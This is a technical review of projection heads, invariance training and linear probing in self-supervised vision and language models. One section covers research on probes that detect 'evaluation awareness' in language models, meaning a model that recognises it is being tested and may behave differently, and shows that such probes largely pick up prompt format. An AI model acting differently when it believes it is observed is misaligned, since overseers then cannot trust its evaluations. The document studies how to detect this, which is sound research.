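People who dispute that invariance training discards useful information usually argue that only the last few layers become invariant. SimCLR computes its loss on z, the output of the projection head, so h, the layer before the head, may keep information that z has lost.

The reply cannot hold for every property. Ericsson and colleagues discarded the head before fitting their probes, but could still recover little about the spotlight's colour from the Appearance model. At least some of the loss therefore occurs inside the backbone. It is unclear how much occurs there, and how far back one has to go to find the missing property.

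### Predicting the transformation before and after the head

Chen and colleagues suspected that the head removes properties such as colour and orientation because doing so lowers the loss. They tested this by training small neural networks as probes to identify which transformation an image had undergone. For this experiment they added rotation, Gaussian noise and a Sobel filter, which turns a picture into a map of its edges, to the usual crops and colour changes. They also made the head's output the same size as h, 2,048 numbers, so that a probe on the head's output would not be at a disadvantage from having a smaller input. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

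| Property to predict | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Rotation (0°, 90°, 180° or 270°) | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or noisy | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

The rotation result best supports the claim that earlier layers keep the information. The probe identified the angle two times in three before the head and did no better than guessing after it. Noise and edge-filtering left faint traces in the head's output. Greyscale is an exception. The probe still recognised it 97.4% of the time after the head, so even the layer that the loss acts on can stay sensitive to an augmentation used throughout training.

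The experiment compares two layers of the same network but does not include a network trained without rotation, so it cannot show whether rotation training also reduced the information about rotation in h. A backbone can hold far more of this information than its head and still hold less than it would have without rotation training. The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that such a reduction does occur, since a linear probe predicted the angle less accurately after they added rotation to a MoCo network's augmentations.

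The head also affects what the backbone learns. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier on h was more than 10 percentage points better at recognising ImageNet objects than one on z. They also found that training with a non-linear head gave a backbone about 3 points better than training with a linear head, and more than 10 points better than training with no head.

With a linear head, z = Wh for some matrix W. Chen and colleagues found that a 2,048 by 2,048 W had only a few large eigenvalues, which indicates that it is close to low-rank. Most directions in h then have little effect on z, so two images can differ greatly along those directions while the loss barely changes.

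Appalaraju, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning*, reconstructed images from the vectors at each layer. The vectors from before the head gave the best reconstructions. This agrees with the probe results, and reconstruction does not require choosing in advance which property to look for.

### Cutting the network at different layers

If the layers nearest the loss are the most specialised, the best layer to keep is not necessarily the one just before the head. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) treat where to cut the network as a choice. After training a network with layers 1 to L, the researcher discards layers t + 1 to L and fits a probe to layer t. Bordes and colleagues call this guillotine regularization and point out that people who reuse networks for new tasks had done it long before projection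 heads existed.

In one experiment, researchers put a three-layer head on a ResNet-50, trained the network with several methods and fitted a linear probe to every layer. With self-supervised methods, ImageNet accuracy was as much as 30 points lower at the last layer of the head than at the backbone. With ordinary training on labels, the last layer of the head gave the highest accuracy. The drop therefore depends on how the training task differs from the probe's task, not on having a head or on the layer being at the end of the network.

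A second experiment used computer-rendered scenes in which the researchers controlled the rotation of an object, the hue of the floor, and the hue and position of a spotlight. They used linear regressions to predict these properties from the pooled output of each block of layers. After SimCLR training, all the properties were easier to recover before the head than inside it. Rotation was easiest to recover from the fourth and last block of the backbone, but the spotlight's hue was easiest to recover from the third. The fourth block produces longer vectors than the third, so a reduction in vector length cannot explain why the hue became harder to recover. Part of the decline therefore happened inside the backbone, where Ericsson and colleagues had found much the same property missing.

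Networks trained without an invariance loss show a similar pattern. Bordes and colleagues trained one network on labels to predict the object's rotation. Rotation was easiest to recover from the last layer, and the spotlight's position from three to five layers earlier.

Probes sometimes do better when part of the head is kept. With SimCLR, the backbone was best for ImageNet when the probe had all the labels. The first layer of the head was better when the probe had only 1% of the labels, and also for EuroSAT (satellite images) and CLEVR (rendered scenes with simple shapes).

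Bordes and colleagues tested whether the mismatch between tasks causes the gap by keeping SimCLR's loss and changing which images counted as a pair. When pairs were two photographs from the same ImageNet class, the head's output gave much better ImageNet accuracy than the backbone. When pairs were neighbouring images, as judged by a network trained earlier, the gap between backbone and head shrank on several tasks. They also trained a generative model to generate images from each layer's vectors. After ordinary SimCLR training, images generated from the head's last layers no longer showed a dog's breed, but after training on class pairs, the breed stayed the same in images from every layer. The head loses what varies within a pair, and also finer detail that is not needed to match the pairs.

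Accuracy at the head can also be a poor guide to accuracy at the backbone. When Bordes and colleagues varied settings such as SimCLR's temperature and the learning rate of two other methods, accuracy changed considerably at the head but hardly at all at the backbone.

### What invariance requires of the head

Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, offers a mathematical account of why the head loses information about augmentations. Write g for the head, so that z = g(h). The head's Jacobian J is the matrix of its derivatives: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in z changes when the j-th number in h changes. A small step δ in h then moves z by about Jδ, and the squared length of that movement is

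‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ (JᵀJ) δ

The matrix G = JᵀJ therefore gives the length of any small step in h after it passes through the head. Chaudhry calls G the pullback metric.

Now take an augmentation with a continuous setting ξ, such as the angle of a rotation. As ξ varies, the backbone's output f(t_ξ(x)) moves along a curve, and at each point the curve has a direction v = dh/dξ. If the head's output does not change along the curve, the chain rule gives

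0 = dz/dξ = Jv, and so vᵀGv = ‖Jv‖² = 0

If v is not zero, G is singular because it assigns zero length to a nonzero step. Two nearby points on the curve have the same output to first order, and nothing computed from z can recover the step between them. An augmentation with several settings has one such direction for each setting. Chaudhry calls the space spanned by these directions V_aug, and G assigns zero length to every step in it.

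A backbone with two outputs makes this concrete. Suppose it places each image at the point h = (r cos ξ, r sin ξ), where the angle ξ is the hue and the radius r is 1 for a car and 2 for a truck. Let the head compute the radius, z = √(h₁² + h₂²). Then

J = (cos ξ, sin ξ), v = (−r sin ξ, r cos ξ), Jv = 0

The head's output separates cars from trucks and is exactly invariant to hue, while the backbone keeps information about both hue and vehicle type. A linear head could not do this with the same backbone. The points h and −h represent the same vehicle in opposite hues, and a linear head would map them to opposite outputs, which are equal only if both are zero. For a linear head to work, the backbone would have to represent hue and vehicle type along separate directions.

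Chaudhry states the loss in terms of Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate a quantity from noisy measurements. If every number in a vector y carries independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Fisher information that y holds about ξ is ‖dy/dξ‖²/σ². In the example this is r²/σ² before the head and zero after it. With several settings the Fisher information becomes a matrix, and its rank counts how many independent combinations of settings one can estimate. Chaudhry's theorem is

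rank(I_z) ≤ rank(I_h) − dim(V_aug)

where I_h and I_z are the matrices before and after the head. The directions that span V_aug are the backbone's own responses to the augmentation, so the rank of I_h equals the dimension of V_aug and the right-hand side is zero. An exactly invariant head keeps no first-order information about the settings.

The theorem does not show that the backbone keeps this information, because its proof assumes that the backbone is not already invariant. Chaudhry justifies this assumption by the backbone's random starting weights and high capacity, but random starting weights describe a network before training, and the dispute is about what training does to the backbone. If training had made the backbone invariant as well, v would be zero, V_aug would have no dimensions, and the head would have nothing to remove. Finding that the head has lost a property therefore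 does not show whether the backbone has kept it. The theorem also does not cover augmentations without a continuous setting, such as left-right flips.

The same algebra does help to explain how the backbone could be spared. The gradient that reaches h through the head is Jᵀ(∂L/∂z), where L is the loss. Its component along v is

vᵀJᵀ(∂L/∂z) = (Jv)ᵀ(∂L/∂z) = 0

Once the head's output no longer depends on a direction in the backbone's representation, the loss has no gradient that would make the backbone remove or keep variation along it. How much of that variation remains depends on how much the backbone had already removed and on other influences during training.

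One such force is weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training. Chaudhry proves a second theorem about linear heads, assuming that training shrinks every direction that does not help lower the loss. The directions that the head discards then fade from the backbone too, and the rank of the backbone's output falls to at most the head's number of outputs. A ResNet-50 with a linear head of 128 outputs would use at most 128 of its 2,048 dimensions. A non-linear head does not impose this limit, because it can discard different directions at different points, as in the example with the circle.

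The backbone also has little time to lose the property if the head becomes invariant quickly. In another part of the analysis, Chaudhry assumes that the head adapts faster than the backbone, then measures the relative size of their updates. Relative to the size of the weights, the head's updates were 90 times as large as the backbone's with Swish, a common activation function, but only 0.9 times as large with batch normalization, a standard component that rescales activations during training. Heads in ordinary use may therefore not adapt faster than the backbone.

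### How much the head removes in practice

Chaudhry also trained networks with SimCLR, with rotation as one of the augmentations, and fitted probes to predict the rotation angle. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50, ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, and the non-linear probe has two layers.

| Network and images | Linear probe, before the head | Linear probe, after the head | Non-linear probe, before the head | Non-linear probe, after the head |
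|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52.3 | 37.6 | 55.5 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 44.5 | 34.2 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 40.8 | 34.9 | 44.2 | 40.9 |

All the probes did worse after the head, but their losses were smaller than theory suggests for an exactly invariant head, and smaller than the fall to chance that Chen and colleagues found for rotation. In the vision transformer, the head reduced the spread of an image's rotated versions by a factor of about 4,000, yet the non-linear probe lost only 3.4 points.

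Most of that reduction is a change of scale. The head shrank the average distance between rotated versions of one image 64-fold, but it also shrank the distance between object classes 56-fold. Relative to the distance between classes, the rotated versions were only about 1.1 times closer together. A probe can undo a uniform change of scale by using larger weights, so a large reduction in distance is weak evidence that information was lost.

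When Chaudhry increased the depth of the head on a ResNet-18 from one layer to three, linear-probe accuracy rose from 68.1% to 75.2% at the backbone and fell from 64.2% to 51.1% at the head's output. One would expect this if a more capable head does more of the work of satisfying the loss and the backbone does less.

### The same output from different backbones

Chaudhry's theorem leaves open what the backbone holds. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows with a very short construction that the output alone can never settle this. Let h be a representation and c the head that turns it into a prediction. Choose any property q(x) of the input, for instance its hue, and define

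h_q(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c_q(u, v) = c(u)

The new representation has an extra coordinate that contains the hue, and the new head ignores it. For every input,

c_q(h_q(x)) = c(h(x))

The predictions and loss are identical on any dataset, but a probe can now read the hue directly from the representation. One can also reverse the construction by deleting a coordinate that the head was ignoring. The output can therefore be perfectly invariant to hue whether the representation holds the exact hue or nothing about it.

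Sevetlidis turns this into a general rule. We can infer a property of the representation from the predictor only if the representation has that property in every permitted pair of representation and head that yields the predictor. Restricting the permitted pairs can therefore make the inference valid. For example, if the head is injective on the vectors that occur, so that it maps different vectors to different outputs, then an invariant output implies an invariant representation.

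The paper deals with supervised predictors, but its algebra requires only that the loss depend on the representation through the head's output. SimCLR's loss depends on h through z in the same way, so the construction also applies to projection heads. A low contrastive loss is therefore no evidence of whether the backbone has kept or removed hue.

The construction shows what is possible, but training may still favour one outcome over another. Sevetlidis provides some evidence from Waterbirds, a dataset in which a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. He trained ResNet-18 networks with five methods and ten random seeds each, and chose versions that performed about equally well, with average test accuracy between 87.7% and 89.0%. A linear probe for the background scored 88.7% after ordinary training, 89.3% when the loss penalised changes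 under augmentation, and 82.1% when the representation had to pass through a narrow bottleneck.

Networks with nearly the same accuracy on birds can thus differ in how well probes can read the background from them. But the differences are modest, and the background was easy to read even with the bottleneck. The result for the augmentation penalty is not very surprising, because penalizing sensitivity to augmentations does not directly train the network to discard the background.

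### What projection heads encode

The projection head's output cannot contain information that is missing from the backbone, by the data processing inequality, but it can make some properties easier to find. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) provides evidence of this for object co-occurrence, which random crops introduce into training by accident.

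Two crops of one photograph may show different objects, such as a plate of food and a fork. Aubret and colleagues used a trained classifier to label crops and estimated that about 15% of ImageNet pairs show different objects under standard settings. The loss pulls the representations of such pairs together, so the network may learn which objects tend to appear in the same scene.

To test this, they cut single objects out of photographs, which removed the surrounding scene. They averaged the vectors for each object category at a given layer and computed the similarity of each pair of categories. They then compared these similarities with how often each pair appears together in large collections of annotated scenes, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none.

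Agreement was usually better inside the head than at the end of the backbone. On scenes from the COCO dataset, tau rose from 0.09 at the backbone to 0.33 in the head for a vision transformer trained with DINO, which trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. For a ResNet-50 trained with BYOL, a related method, tau rose from 0.04 to 0.22 and then fell to −0.05 in the next block of the head. Agreement peaks in the early and middle layers of the head and tends to be low in the layer where the loss is applied.

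Aubret and colleagues also trained networks with and without a non-linear head. On COCO scenes, the non-linear head raised tau from 0.04 to 0.14 for SimCLR and from 0.02 to 0.23 for BYOL. The head's layers also matched people's judgements of which objects are alike better than the backbone did.

The comparison slightly favours the head, because it uses the best value within each block of the head but only a single value for the backbone. Kendall's tau also describes distances between categories without using a trained probe, so a probe fitted for the purpose might recover the same relations from the backbone. Still, relations between objects seem easier to read from the head, which is a good reason not to assume that an earlier layer is better for every property.

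### Large pretrained encoders

Most of the experiments so far used networks their researchers had trained, often on small images. Chaudhry also examined published networks whose heads are available. He changed the rotation, hue, saturation and blur of test images in small steps and measured how far the vectors spread out. Under hue changes, the spread was about 2,500 times smaller after the head than before it in a vision transformer trained with DINO, and about 220 times smaller in a DINO ResNet-50. These figures again include changes of overall scale. But the average cosine similarity between an altered image and its original also rose, which a change of scale cannot explain.

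In VICReg, by contrast, which penalises duplication among the numbers in the head's output, the head increased the spread under changes of saturation and blur. For rotation, hue and saturation, the cosine similarity between altered and original images fell by about 0.4 across the head. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because the ResNet's final outputs are never negative, which keeps their cosine similarities high. Even so, the claim that the head removes information about augmentations does not fit all self-supervised methods equally well.

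*Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) extends the SimCLR experiment to a much wider range of image transformations, including changes of style and quality. The researchers trained probes to identify the transformation from frozen embeddings. All six encoders they tested, including SimCLR, retained enough information to identify dozens of transformations. The researchers also held back some transformations and tested whether a probe could place them in the right group. On new examples of style transfer, CLIP and ALIGN, which learn to match images with captions, did better than MAE and CAN, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. This is the opposite of what one might expect, because filling in an image requires information about its style and matching a caption often does not. The caption-trained encoders either kept more information about style than their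 training seems to require or arranged it in a way that generalises better.

Caption matching resembles invariance training in that many different images fit the same caption, so the loss rewards the output for dropping details that captions seldom mention, such as an object's exact position. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found that a large encoder trained only to match images and videos with text had learned strong features for a variety of other tasks, including locating objects. The best features for those tasks were in intermediate layers, and the researchers used further training to bring them to the output. This strongly supports looking in earlier layers, although good performance on a task does not show how much of any single property a layer has kept.

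Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern for text in *Layer by Layer*. They tested embeddings from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. Most of these models were trained to predict words without an invariance loss, so the result concerns specialisation near the output in general.

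Middle layers can also lose information. Skean and colleagues found that in models that predict the next word, activations concentrate in fewer directions in the middle of the network and spread out again towards the end. This does not prove that the middle layers permanently lose information, because the measure describes only the geometry of the activations, and information missing from all token positions could not return in a later layer. But the concentration may make some properties harder for a simple probe to find at that depth. Bordes and colleagues' experiments with rendered scenes provide more direct evidence of a decline before the head, since the spotlight's hue was harder to recover from the fourth block than from the third.

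Designers can also remove a property from the encoder deliberately. *ContentVec* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes speaker information from HuBERT, an earlier speech encoder that learns by predicting a cluster label for each hidden stretch of sound. Qian and colleagues converted all recordings to one voice before computing the labels, so that the labels would carry little information about the speaker. They also altered the voice in two copies of each recording and added a contrastive loss that makes the encoder's representations of the two copies similar. Finally, they gave the label predictor a separate description of the speaker, so the encoder did not have to supply one. Probes identified speakers much less accurately from ContentVec than from HuBERT, while the encoder kept most of the information about what was said.

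ContentVec's training loss discourages speaker information in the representation that later users keep, and the network gets the speaker's identity from elsewhere when it needs it. In SimCLR, a head sits between the backbone and the loss, and nothing else in the network supplies the colour or angle of an image. The case for looking at earlier layers is therefore strongest when the loss acts only near the output. It weakens as the loss is applied further back in the network, and is weakest for some consistency training methods that apply it to every layer at once.

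## The case that discarding nuisance information helps probes

ContentVec's designers removed speaker information because the speaker's identity is of little use for transcribing speech. Some researchers defend invariance in general on the same grounds. A probe has to learn from a limited number of labelled examples which differences between vectors matter, and each nuisance in the representation adds a difference that the probe may wrongly rely on. This view rests on theory about ideal encoders and on evidence from real encoders that nuisances harm probes.

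### What an ideal encoder offers a linear probe

In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) use augmentations to define which inputs are equivalent. Two inputs belong to the same equivalence class if augmentation can turn one into the other without changing its label. These classes play the same role as the orbits in the earlier argument about exact invariance. A task is invariant if all members of each class have the same label. If colour is the nuisance in the four-image example, there are two classes, cars and trucks, and naming the vehicle is an invariant task.

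Dubois and colleagues ask for an encoder f that allows some linear probe to solve each invariant task perfectly. They also want probes fitted to only a few examples to do as well as possible, even if the fitting procedure picks the worst of the probes that suit those examples equally well. Their theorem states that an encoder achieves both aims if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. A linear probe can identify an input's equivalence class from f(x).
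2. The encoder is invariant, so f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ are equivalent.
3. The vectors f(x) span at least k − 1 dimensions, where k is the number of equivalence classes.

The third condition is needed because a task may group the classes in any way. Suppose an encoder places cats, dogs, oranges and lemons at the corners of a square. A linear probe can separate any single corner from the rest, but no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In three dimensions, the encoder can place the four classes at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a plane can separate any group from the rest. A more flexible probe needs fewer dimensions, and an unrestricted probe needs only one.

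Invariance reduces the number of labels a probe needs. Without it, a probe could classify the training examples from a class correctly and other members of the same class wrongly. With it, one labelled example is enough for the whole class, so the probe can err only on classes that were absent from its training data. If there are k equally likely classes and n training examples, the probability that a new input comes from an absent class is

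(1 − 1/k)ⁿ

which is also the worst expected error rate that Dubois and colleagues derive. For the two classes of vehicle, seven examples bring it below 1%. If the encoder also has to support colour tasks, there are four classes, and the same guarantee takes 17 examples. Probes usually do better than the worst case, but the formula shows why the researchers recommend augmentations that are as strong as possible without changing the label.

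They tested this advice on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by training four encoders with augmentations at 25% to 200% of the usual strength. Probes needed fewer labels on encoders trained with stronger augmentation. Stronger augmentation also raised the accuracy of a contrastive method from 48.7% to 51.0%. These gains are modest, and the theory is highly idealised. It assumes unlimited unlabelled data, treats every augmentation as either preserving labels or not, and counts all invariant tasks, including pointless ones.

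The theorem requires invariance in the layer that the probe reads, but in SimCLR the projection head can be invariant even if the backbone is not. Dubois and colleagues therefore removed the head from one of the two views, so that the loss acts directly on the backbone's output for that view. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 45.8% on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, most of their method's advantage over SimCLR came from using a longer vector. The theory gives a reason to want an invariant backbone, but these experiments are little evidence that it is much better than an invariant head.

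### When contrastive training isolates content from style

Whether contrastive training can produce such a filter is a separate question. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove that it can under certain conditions. They assume that hidden variables generate each image. The content variables c stay the same under augmentation, while the style variables s may change. Style may depend on content, as when most cars are red. The encoder g minimises

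E[ ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² ] − H(g(x))

where x̃ is an augmented copy of x and H is entropy. The first term pulls the two copies together. The second rewards the encoder for spreading images out, which it can do only by keeping content, since any dependence on style would increase the first term. The theorem states that an encoder that minimises this loss contains all the information about c and no other information about the image. With many wrong candidates, the InfoNCE loss approaches the same form, so the result applies approximately to SimCLR.

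The conditions are demanding. The process that turns hidden variables into images must be smooth and invertible, every combination of the hidden variables' values must be possible, and augmentation must have some chance of changing each style variable. The encoder must output exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, and training must find the best possible solution.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, a non-linear probe recovered content almost perfectly. Its R² for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. A probe can predict style from content when the two are correlated, so the encoder may have discarded style despite the higher score.

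Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered scenes containing one of seven objects. With large random crops as the main augmentation, a probe predicted the background's hue with an R² of 1.00 but classified the object correctly only 28% of the time. When they added colour distortion, the R² for hue fell to 0.01 and accuracy on the object rose to 97%. Discarding hue evidently helped the encoder learn about objects, which is consistent with the earlier work on feature suppression. This does not show that removing hue from a representation that already encodes the object would help a probe. That depends on how probes use nuisance information when they have it.

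### A probe that detected prompt format

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers have therefore trained probes to determine whether a model's activations distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, the requests that users make. Evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks and have rigid layouts, such as multiple-choice questions, while deployment prompts are conversational, so a probe could score well just by detecting the layout.

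Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and another language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions without mentioning a test. The evaluation prompts in a casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, matched for length, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

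| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Openings of benchmark dialogues | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and almost always wrong on the other two kinds. The results were similar at the other layers. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

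The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned to recognise the source of a prompt's content. All its deployment prompts began as ShareGPT requests, and none of its evaluation prompts did. Devbunova's test cannot rule this out because the held-out prompts came from the same four collections. The standard probe's result does not depend on whether the paired probe learned to recognise the source.

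In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found a similar confound in a dataset that several studies use to score such probes. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained separated the two labels with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

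### Measuring reliance on a nuisance

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a two-line example why accuracy cannot reveal this problem. Let the target T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every input with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every input with T = 0 scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank all positive examples above all negative ones and have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when N changes.

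Klein measures this dependence by editing the text so that only the nuisance changes:

CF_N = (mean change in the score when an edit flips N) / (mean difference in score between the two target classes)

The sign is positive if the score moves in the direction expected from the training correlation. A value of 0 means no net shift, and a value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target does.

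One experiment trained probes to detect a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service, with the opinion of the food as the nuisance. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training data. Among probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, CF_N ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, meaning that rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score more than halfway to the opposite class. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing the gender in a biography gave CF_N values from 0.09 to 0.42. The probe's training data mattered more than any natural association. First-person references to the writer are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, but probes relied on them when the training data made them correlate with sentiment.

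A synthetic experiment by Klein shows how this happens. Each representation is

x = T u + N v + noise

where u and v are the directions that encode the target and the nuisance, each of length 1. Let ρ be the fraction of training examples in which T and N agree. A simple probe takes the difference between the average vectors of the two target classes as its direction w. With T and N each split evenly, N = 1 in a fraction ρ of the examples with T = 1 and in a fraction 1 − ρ of those with T = 0, so on average

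w = u + (2ρ − 1) v

If u and v are perpendicular, flipping N changes the score by w·v = 2ρ − 1, while changing T alone changes it by w·u = 1. CF_N is therefore 2ρ − 1, which is 0 for balanced data and 0.8 when ρ is 0.9. Klein obtained about 0 and 0.75 in simulations, with similar results for every kind of probe that did not use nuisance labels.

If the layer did not encode the nuisance at all, v would be zero and so would CF_N, however strong the correlation in the training data. Similarly, if the layer were exactly invariant to prompt format, a rewritten user request would have the same vector as the original. The standard probe labelled none of the original requests as evaluation, so it would not have labelled any of the rewritten ones as evaluation either. The probe could still rely on another confound, such as the subject matter of benchmark questions.

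Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this argument. Suppose a probe is trained on data from one source, such as photographs, and then used on another, such as sketches, and that the correct label for any input is the same in both. The best probes for the first source are guaranteed to be the best for the second if and only if the representation keeps the information needed to predict the label and both sources produce the same set of vectors. If sketches produce vectors that never occur for photographs, nothing in the training data determines how the probe will classify them.

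### Evidence from pathology

If these arguments are right, removing a nuisance from a real encoder should make its probes more reliable. Pathology provides a test, because tissue images show traces of the staining process and scanner as well as of disease. De Jong and colleagues (*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, 2025) found that classifiers built on pathology encoders often confused cancer types because the images came from the same medical centre.

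Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 encoders on images of lymph nodes. Nearest-neighbour probes identified the medical centre with 91% to 100% balanced accuracy, so none of the encoders had discarded it. The encoders differed in whether an image lay closer to images of the same tissue class from other centres or to images of the other class from its own centre. Linear probes lost less accuracy to misleading correlations on encoders where tissue class dominated these distances. The encoders also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not show that the weaker influence of the centre caused the smaller loss.

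In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten existing encoders to make them less sensitive to scanner and stain. An index of how much more strongly neighbouring images are grouped by biology than by medical centre rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. Every model's average score on 63 whole-slide tasks also rose, and the mean across models went from 54.9 to 56.6. On smaller image tiles, linear-probe scores rose for six models and fell for four, by at most 1.1 points.

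This is the most direct evidence that a filter can help, although some of the gain may come from the additional training. It also suggests that a filter can help without removing a nuisance completely. In one model, clusters in the representation matched medical centres before fine-tuning and tissue classes afterwards. Clusters reflect only the largest differences between vectors, so a probe might still identify the centre.

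### One probe's nuisance is another's target

All the guarantees depend on choosing the right equivalence. Dubois and colleagues guarantee good probes only for tasks whose labels are constant within each equivalence class. For other tasks, their ideal encoder is as harmful as the earlier argument about orbits implies. Ruan and colleagues prove that without some knowledge of the data on which a probe will run, no method of learning representations can be relied on to beat one that gives every input the same vector.

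A nuisance for one probe can be the target of another. In the restaurant reviews, a layer that ignored opinions about food would prevent the service probe's errors, but it would be useless for finding out whether customers liked the food. An occupation probe should ignore gender, but an auditor checking for discrimination may need to detect it. Even prompt format is a legitimate target for someone counting how many benchmark questions a deployed model receives. An encoder can support both uses if it treats the two properties as separate parts of the equivalence class, but this creates more classes, so the guarantee requires more labels and dimensions. Choosing what to discard is even harder when a monitor's target is not known in advance.

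### Balancing the probe's data instead

A researcher can also break the correlation in the probe's training data, which leaves the model unchanged for everyone else who uses it. Devbunova's paired probe used the same frozen activations as the standard probe but avoided most of its errors. In Klein's experiments, balancing the data removed most of the systematic reliance on the nuisance, and CF_N stayed within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes on biographies and product reviews.

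Balanced data does not fully solve the problem, because the target and nuisance directions may overlap. In the synthetic model, w = u when ρ = 0.5, so flipping the nuisance still changes the score by u·v, the cosine between the two directions. As this overlap grew in Klein's simulations, CF_N rose by more than 0.8 for the standard probes, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was 0.65 to 0.83. Even with balanced training data, editing the food opinion typically moved an individual review's service score by a quarter of the gap between the classes, although upward and downward shifts largely cancelled out.

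Klein also tested a filter in the probe instead of the model, removing the directions that distinguish the nuisance classes before fitting a logistic regression. On biographies with correlated training data, this reduced CF_N from 0.22 to 0.07 with equivalent accuracy. The filter requires nuisance labels, but it leaves the layer unchanged, so other users can still probe it for gender.

Both remedies require the researcher to identify the nuisance first, and some nuisances are easy to overlook. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. The choice of that wording also seems to matter. Noël placed identical tasks inside 36 combinations of evaluation and deployment wording and measured how well the resulting probes worked on models of different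 sizes. Depending on the wording, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. A balanced dataset therefore needs many wordings as well as matched tasks.

Invariance training has an advantage when the people fitting probes cannot collect balanced data. For example, a hospital may have most of its cancer cases from one scanner and most of its healthy tissue from another. Corrections applied outside the encoder have limited effect. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with a correction of the representations and still found drops in performance between medical centres. The models that Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned became more robust on images from five centres that had contributed no fine-tuning data, so a hospital could benefit from this kind of training without supplying data.

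## Is the information gone or only harder to read?

Researchers usually check whether training has removed a property by fitting a probe. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the layer must contain something that predicts the property in those inputs. A failure is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes, which different tests identify. The property may be absent from the layer, or its effect may be too small to stand out from other variation. The layer may encode it in a non-linear form that a linear probe cannot use. Training may also have moved it to a direction or token position that the probe does not read.

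| Why the probe failed | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| The property moved to another direction | A new probe of the same kind, trained on the changed layer, succeeds |
| The property moved to another token position | A new probe at that position succeeds |
| The encoding is non-linear | A retrained linear probe fails, but a larger probe succeeds |
| The effect is weak against noise | Larger probes help little, but a large test set shows accuracy slightly above chance |
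| The property is absent | Inputs that differ only in this property produce identical vectors |

Failed probes can make absence more likely but never prove it, because a better probe might succeed.

### Small shifts can be easy to read

Suppose a hint in a prompt shifts an activation along one direction, by +a when the hint is present and −a when it is absent, and that both cases are equally common. All other differences between prompts add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s along the same direction. A probe that reads this direction can do no better than guess from the sign, which gives

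accuracy = Φ(a/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a = 2 and s = 1, the accuracy is 97.7%. If training shrinks a to 0.2 and leaves the noise alone, accuracy falls to 57.9%. If training also shrinks s to 0.1, accuracy stays at 97.7%.

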